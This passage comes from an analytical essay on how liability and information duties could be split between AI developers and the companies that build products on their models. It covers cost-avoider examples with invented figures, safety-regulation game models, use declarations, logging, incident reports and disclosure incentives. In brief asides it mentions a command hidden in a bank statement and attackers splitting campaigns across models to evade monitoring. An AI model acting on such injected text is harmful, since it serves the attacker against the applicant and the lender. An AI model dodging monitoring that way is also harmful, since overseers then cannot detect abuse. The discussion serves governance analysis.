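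Hennis, who writes for a company that trains businesses in AI governance, concludes that a developer should answer for the agent's design and the limits the developer declared, and a deployer for the tasks and access it gave the agent. This division works well when a bank instructs its assistant to delete old files and it does, but is harder to apply when several people have given instructions. The loan company writes the system prompt, the officer uploads the file, and a dishonest applicant may have hidden a command in a bank statement. When Whisper adds a sentence to a transcript during a patient's silence, nobody has instructed it to, so a court would have to go back to asking which company could have found the fault.

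## Ways to supply the missing information, and what they cost

Often more than one company could have found a fault. Both the loan company and the model's developer, for example, could discover by testing that the loan company's assistant confuses gross and net pay. The cheapest cost avoider test, which Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) developed in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, is one way to choose between them. Under this test, the cost of learning about a fault counts along with the cost of fixing it.

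### One model, 10,000 products

Suppose 10,000 integrators build products on one model. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Flaw | Cost if the developer deals with it | Cost if the integrators deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| General: the model invents figures when a table has gaps | $2 million, once | $5,000 each, or $50 million |
| Product-specific: an assistant misapplies one bank's lending rules | $20,000 per product, or $200 million | $5,000 each, or $50 million |

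The developer can deal with the general flaw for a twenty-fifth of what the integrators would spend. For product-specific flaws, the integrators would spend a quarter of what the developer would, because the developer would have to learn about 10,000 businesses from scratch.

Putting the duty on the wrong company can mean that nobody fixes the flaw. Suppose the general flaw causes an average of $600 of harm per product, or $6 million across 10,000 products. It would be worthwhile for the developer to fix it for $2 million. But an integrator that has to pay for the harm would rather pay $600 in damages than $5,000 for its own repair. The integrators could each give the developer $200 to fix the flaw, but someone would have to organise 10,000 companies that mostly don't know one another.

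The answer also depends on how many products the flaw affects. If it affects only products that read financial tables, and there are fewer than 400 of them, the integrators can deal with it for less than $2 million. A developer therefore needs at least a rough count of what its customers build before anyone can identify the cheapest cost avoider.

The developer also has to hear about the flaw, but an integrator that finds it has little to gain from a report that mostly helps 9,999 other companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem with checking AI systems in general, where each deployer pays the full cost and gets only a small share of the benefit.

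*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with many caveats, that AI developers, rather than users or operators, are the cheapest cost avoiders. The claim is plausible for general flaws. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which the model's developer can prevent more reliably than each agent maker could separately. The claim is much less plausible for problems involving the bank's lending rules.

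Even where the test gives a clear answer, the companies may not know it in time. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as a collision between a diver and a swimmer. If neither knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom a court will blame. Each party's care also reduces the other's risk of liability, so both take too little. The developer may assume that the loan company will have ordinary software check the pay figures, while the loan company assumes that the developer will retrain the model. The paper finds that fines work better here, because a party that skips its assigned precaution is fined whether or not an accident follows. It concedes that this describes an ideal regulator that companies have not captured.

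### When an integrator cannot pay

The example so far assumes that whoever causes harm can pay for it. Suppose a product-specific flaw has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, an expected loss of $10,000. A $5,000 test that finds the flaw is worth the money. But an integrator with only $200,000 can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $2,000 and it saves money by not testing. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

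If the law made the developer pay the other $800,000, its expected loss would be $8,000 per product. It still wouldn't spend $20,000 on testing the product itself, but it could refuse to serve integrators that had not run the $5,000 test, give them a discount for running it, or require insurance. The developer would need to see a test report but would not need to understand lending. None of this works for a developer that has published its model's files and doesn't know who its integrators are.

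*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) summarises an earlier study by Hay and Spier that reached a similar conclusion about ordinary products. If users can pay for the harm they cause, and everyone can see how much manufacturers invest in safety, holding users liable is enough. Otherwise, making manufacturers cover what users can't pay may help.

De Chiara and colleagues examine an AI developer whose investment in accuracy nobody else can see. In their model, liability motivates the developer to invest. But a doctor or architect who can shift the blame to the developer has less reason to check the system's answers. Holding these users liable instead is worthwhile only if it gets them to check, and once the technology is accurate enough, their checks may no longer be worth the effort. A compromise would let users escape liability if they had supervised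 the system properly. A court could apply that rule only with evidence of what the users had checked.

### When a rule applies only to the specialist

In the worked example, neither company changes its spending in response to the other's. A real developer might spend less on safety if it knew the law would force integrators to make up the difference.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a "generalist" that develops a technology and a "specialist" that adapts it for one field. The two agree on how to split the revenue, the generalist invests, and then the specialist decides whether to invest more. Depending on its costs and revenue, a specialist will improve the technology, sell it as it is, or stay out of the market.

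*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by the same researchers, adds minimum safety standards. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and revenue equals the product's final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. If the companies split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.50. Each company then earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

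Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the companies were already achieving. If the generalist adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 0.49. That costs the specialist 0.2401, just under its revenue of 0.245, so it stays in business. The generalist also receives 0.245 and spends nothing, which leaves it better off than when it earned 0.1875. The rule therefore lowers safety to 0.49.

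With the same equal split, a minimum of 0.38 would cause a larger drop, to 0.38. A minimum of 0.37 would change nothing, because the generalist would earn more by investing as before. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split, safety in their example again falls to 0.49. They prove that for every game of this kind where the two companies share the revenue, there is some weak standard that backfires.

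Standards for both companies can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company keeps 0.25, more than with no regulation. Both companies wanted to invest more, but without a rule, the specialist could promise to and then cut back once the generalist had invested. In another example, with three specialists, a standard for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields, while a standard for the generalist alone raised it slightly in all three.

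The model leaves out the ignorance that makes real duties hard to assign. It assumes that the generalist knows exactly what the specialist will do, that both know each other's costs, and that the regulator can measure safety. A real developer that doesn't know whether a safety standard covers its customers could not cut its spending so precisely. The model also leaves out victims, so safety matters to the companies only because it brings in revenue. Finally, it lets the specialist only add safety, though a real integrator can remove an AI model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

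In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer and several competing integrators and does not find the backfiring effect. In this model, when the developer invests more, the integrators cut back, but never by enough to reduce overall safety. A minimum standard for the integrators never reduces the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of direct competition between integrators. But Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement, and its main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers.

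Backfiring is therefore possible but not predicted. Neither model justifies exempting developers, as the Council of the EU considered doing in 2022 for those that excluded high-risk uses. Tsoy also finds that a developer may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the benefit in fees. Integrators would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but their separate negotiations don't produce that payment, which is the same problem as collecting $200 from each of 10,000 companies.

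### Asking customers what they are building

The least burdensome proposal is a declaration of intended use, in which each customer would tell the developer what its product does, who uses it, and whether it affects matters such as credit, health or children. The developer could then vet customers, test for faults that matter in common uses, and warn the affected customers when it finds one. Anthropic already asks some of these questions at sign-up.

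Customers can lie in their declarations or change their products later. Even so, a false declaration gives the developer a clear reason to withdraw access and makes it easier for a court to blame the integrator. A bigger danger is that the developer collects thousands of forms and never reads them. The forms would then make nobody safer, but they would be evidence of what the developer ought to have known.

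Developers could also use declarations to decide where stricter checks are worthwhile. Before giving full access to the maker of a toy or a medical scribe, a developer could verify the company's identity and ask for test results and proof of insurance. If each check costs $1,000 and 300 of the 10,000 integrators declare a risky use, checking those 300 would cost $300,000, compared with $10 million for checking everyone. Banks already verify their customers' identities by law, and Amazon now requires approval before a brand can sell AI toys.

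Stricter checks give customers a reason to misdescribe their products. The loan company could avoid them by calling its assistant a document summariser. It would help to ask customers for facts, such as whose documents the product reads and who acts on the summary, instead of asking whether the product is risky. The developer, or AWS for a product on Bedrock, could also compare a sample of system prompts with the customers' declarations.

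### Linking requests and recording versions

In its study of agents, Anthropic could not reliably tell which API requests belonged to the same job. An integrator's software could solve this by attaching the same random code to every request in a job. This would make monitoring more accurate and help the developer investigate incidents.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs already accept an optional code for each of an integrator's users, but the code does not show where one job ends and another begins. Attackers would invent a new code for every request, so identifiers would mainly help with honest customers. A code that worked across several developers' models could expose schemes like that of the dating apps, which divided their work among different companies' models. It would also let the developers track innocent people from one product to another.

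Version records kept by both the integrator and the developer would help people investigate a complaint months later, without requiring the developer to store anyone's bank statements. Dated model versions are already common, but a public history of classifier changes is not.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct. The company that controls a layer would then be liable for its failures. A rejected applicant could use the register to find out which companies were involved, which may be hard to do today. The register could not show which layer the error began in, so someone would still need the version records to repeat the decision.

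Colorado has made good records more valuable to developers and deployers. In 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the new law divides fault between developers and deployers by each one's share in discrimination suits over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. A company with good records could use them to show that its share was small, instead of having to rely on argument.

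Dividing fault also keeps any one company from escaping liability entirely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it.

### Reports from companies that see the harm

If the bank had to report serious errors to the loan company, and the loan company had to tell the developer about those that seemed to come from the model, the developer could fix the fault and warn its other customers. Williams and colleagues include incident reports among the duties lawmakers could place on companies that modify models. There is a good precedent in American medicine, where hospitals must notify both the manufacturer and the regulator when a medical device may have caused a death.

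Reports will miss errors that nobody notices. A company may also keep quiet because its report could become evidence against it. A reward would encourage reporting. In the worked example, the developer could pay $10,000 for the first useful report of the general flaw and still prevent $6 million of harm for little more than $2 million. A regulator could also promise not to penalise a company for an error it reported promptly and had not caused through carelessness.

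The reports need common definitions too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts 1,901 AI incidents by who held each position in the chain. Its coders had to work from news articles because the incident databases define "developer" and "deployer" differently. If a toymaker reports itself as the developer because it wrote the toy's software, the company that trained the model may never see the report. A required field for the model's name and version would prevent much of this confusion.

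### Deeper tests and independent custody of logs

Some faults are hard to find through an API. Outside testers given access to a model's internals, its training data or the developer's earlier test results could check the developer's safety claims and publish conclusions that integrators could rely on. The developer could protect the model's files by letting testers work on the developer's computers. The European Commission can already demand access to models for testing.

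Deeper access can also help less than expected. In AuditBench, the best tools worked on the models' outputs. The developer's earlier test results may therefore be more useful to the loan company than access to the model's weights, and they are much easier to share. Testers whom the developer chooses and pays may also avoid conclusions that would lose them future work.

Independent bodies could hold the most sensitive records. A developer or hosting company would send encrypted logs to an organisation that sells no AI products, and its staff could search them for a particular kind of harm and report what they find. The developer could then meet a duty to monitor without reading its customers' text. If several developers used the same body, it could also spot a campaign that attackers had split across those developers' models. NASA does something comparable for American aviation, collecting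 confidential safety reports from pilots and removing identifying details before others use them.

According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and accepted OpenAI's own tool for removing them. OpenAI therefore both held the evidence and removed details from it before its opponents could see it. An independent body could have removed them instead, and would have had nothing to gain from removing too much.

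But a store of many companies' logs would be very attractive to hackers and spies, and governments might demand access for purposes unrelated to safety. Secret military logs could hardly be stored there. It would be safer to leave the logs with each customer and have the independent body send the customer approved searches to run, though a dishonest customer could then alter or delete its records.

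### What the information costs

Every stored conversation creates a privacy risk. The OpenAI order shows that a court may demand chat logs for a dispute unrelated to safety. Counting uses and deleting the text soon afterwards reduces the risk, but removes evidence that an injured person might later need. A developer could keep the text longer only for flagged conversations and reported incidents, as Anthropic partly does, but this would not help an applicant whose unfair rejection was never flagged or reported.

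Integrators have commercial reasons for secrecy. A small company may have spent months writing the system prompt that makes its product better than its rivals', and the developer may be one of those rivals. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude Code and also sells access to Claude to companies that could build competing coding agents. Such a developer could learn about a product before it went on sale by reading the integrator's declaration of intended use. A contract can bar the developer's product teams from seeing this information, but an outsider would struggle to find out whether they had seen it. Having an independent party hold the logs is most valuable when the developer is also a competitor.

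Developers also have secrets to protect. A full account of a model's training data could help a rival copy the model, and a detailed description of a safety filter could help an attacker evade it. Developers may therefore need to show some documents only to testers bound by confidentiality, but they have little reason to withhold the model's error rate on payslips, which would help the loan company far more than a competitor or a criminal.

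Williams and colleagues note that regulation can affect small firms disproportionately. A $5,000 test takes 5% of the revenue of an integrator that earns $100,000 a year, but only 0.005% for one that earns $100 million. Developers could reduce the cost by publishing ready-made tests and letting customers run them at a discount, which would also address Engler and Renda's complaint that pricing by volume discourages testing. Another option is subsidies, which in Tsoy's model increase investment in safety without cutting companies' profits, but taxpayers have to fund them, at least in part.

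Costs and surveillance may also push integrators towards open weights. If 1,000 of the 10,000 integrators moved to a downloadable model, the developer they left could no longer monitor them or send them repairs. Those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave. The reaction to Anthropic's 30-day rule showed that this danger is real. Moving is not always bad for safety, though, since the loan company could test an open-weights model more thoroughly and keep it from changing. The most worrying customers would be those that left to avoid questions and did not intend to do any testing.

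For most products, a developer should begin with declarations, version records and incident reports, which require it to store little or no customer text. Keeping customer text longer is easier to justify for models that could help with attacks on many targets.

### Whether a duty to know would make developers look

A developer that has to report what it finds may investigate less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this problem for companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Mandatory disclosure makes the information worth less to a company, because the company can't publish only the favourable findings as it could under voluntary disclosure, so fewer companies pay for it.

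Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testing the loan model costs $100,000. A good result, which has an even chance, would bring in $300,000 of extra profit, while publishing a bad one would cost $200,000. If the developer can hide a bad result, it expects to gain $150,000 before paying for the test, so it runs the test. If it must publish either way, the expected gain falls to $50,000, so it doesn't. Polinsky and Shavell's full model also includes customers who grow suspicious when a company is silent, but their suspicion is limited because the company may not have tested.

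They find that the same problem can arise when companies are liable only for carelessness. It disappears under strict liability, where companies pay for any harm their products cause, so customers don't need to worry about the risk. But this assumes that victims receive full compensation. The rejected loan applicant probably wouldn't, and didn't choose the product.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by requiring developers to test for risks. A developer that must test its model on silence, long conversations and financial tables gains nothing by remaining ignorant, because skipping the test is a breach. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would do no harm if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. In practice, regulators know too little to do that. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider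 weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps and go out of date faster. It would work better alongside the ordinary legal duty to discover what a reasonable company would have found. The list would ensure a minimum level of testing, and the broader duty would give developers a reason to investigate strange results that no listed test covers.

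A developer's duty to search should also depend on what it can access, but a developer that keeps no records should still have some duty. Every developer can search the web for products advertised as using its model, read incident reports and buy a $99 toy. Developers that store requests can also classify a sample of them. Hosting companies can do the same for traffic that developers never see.
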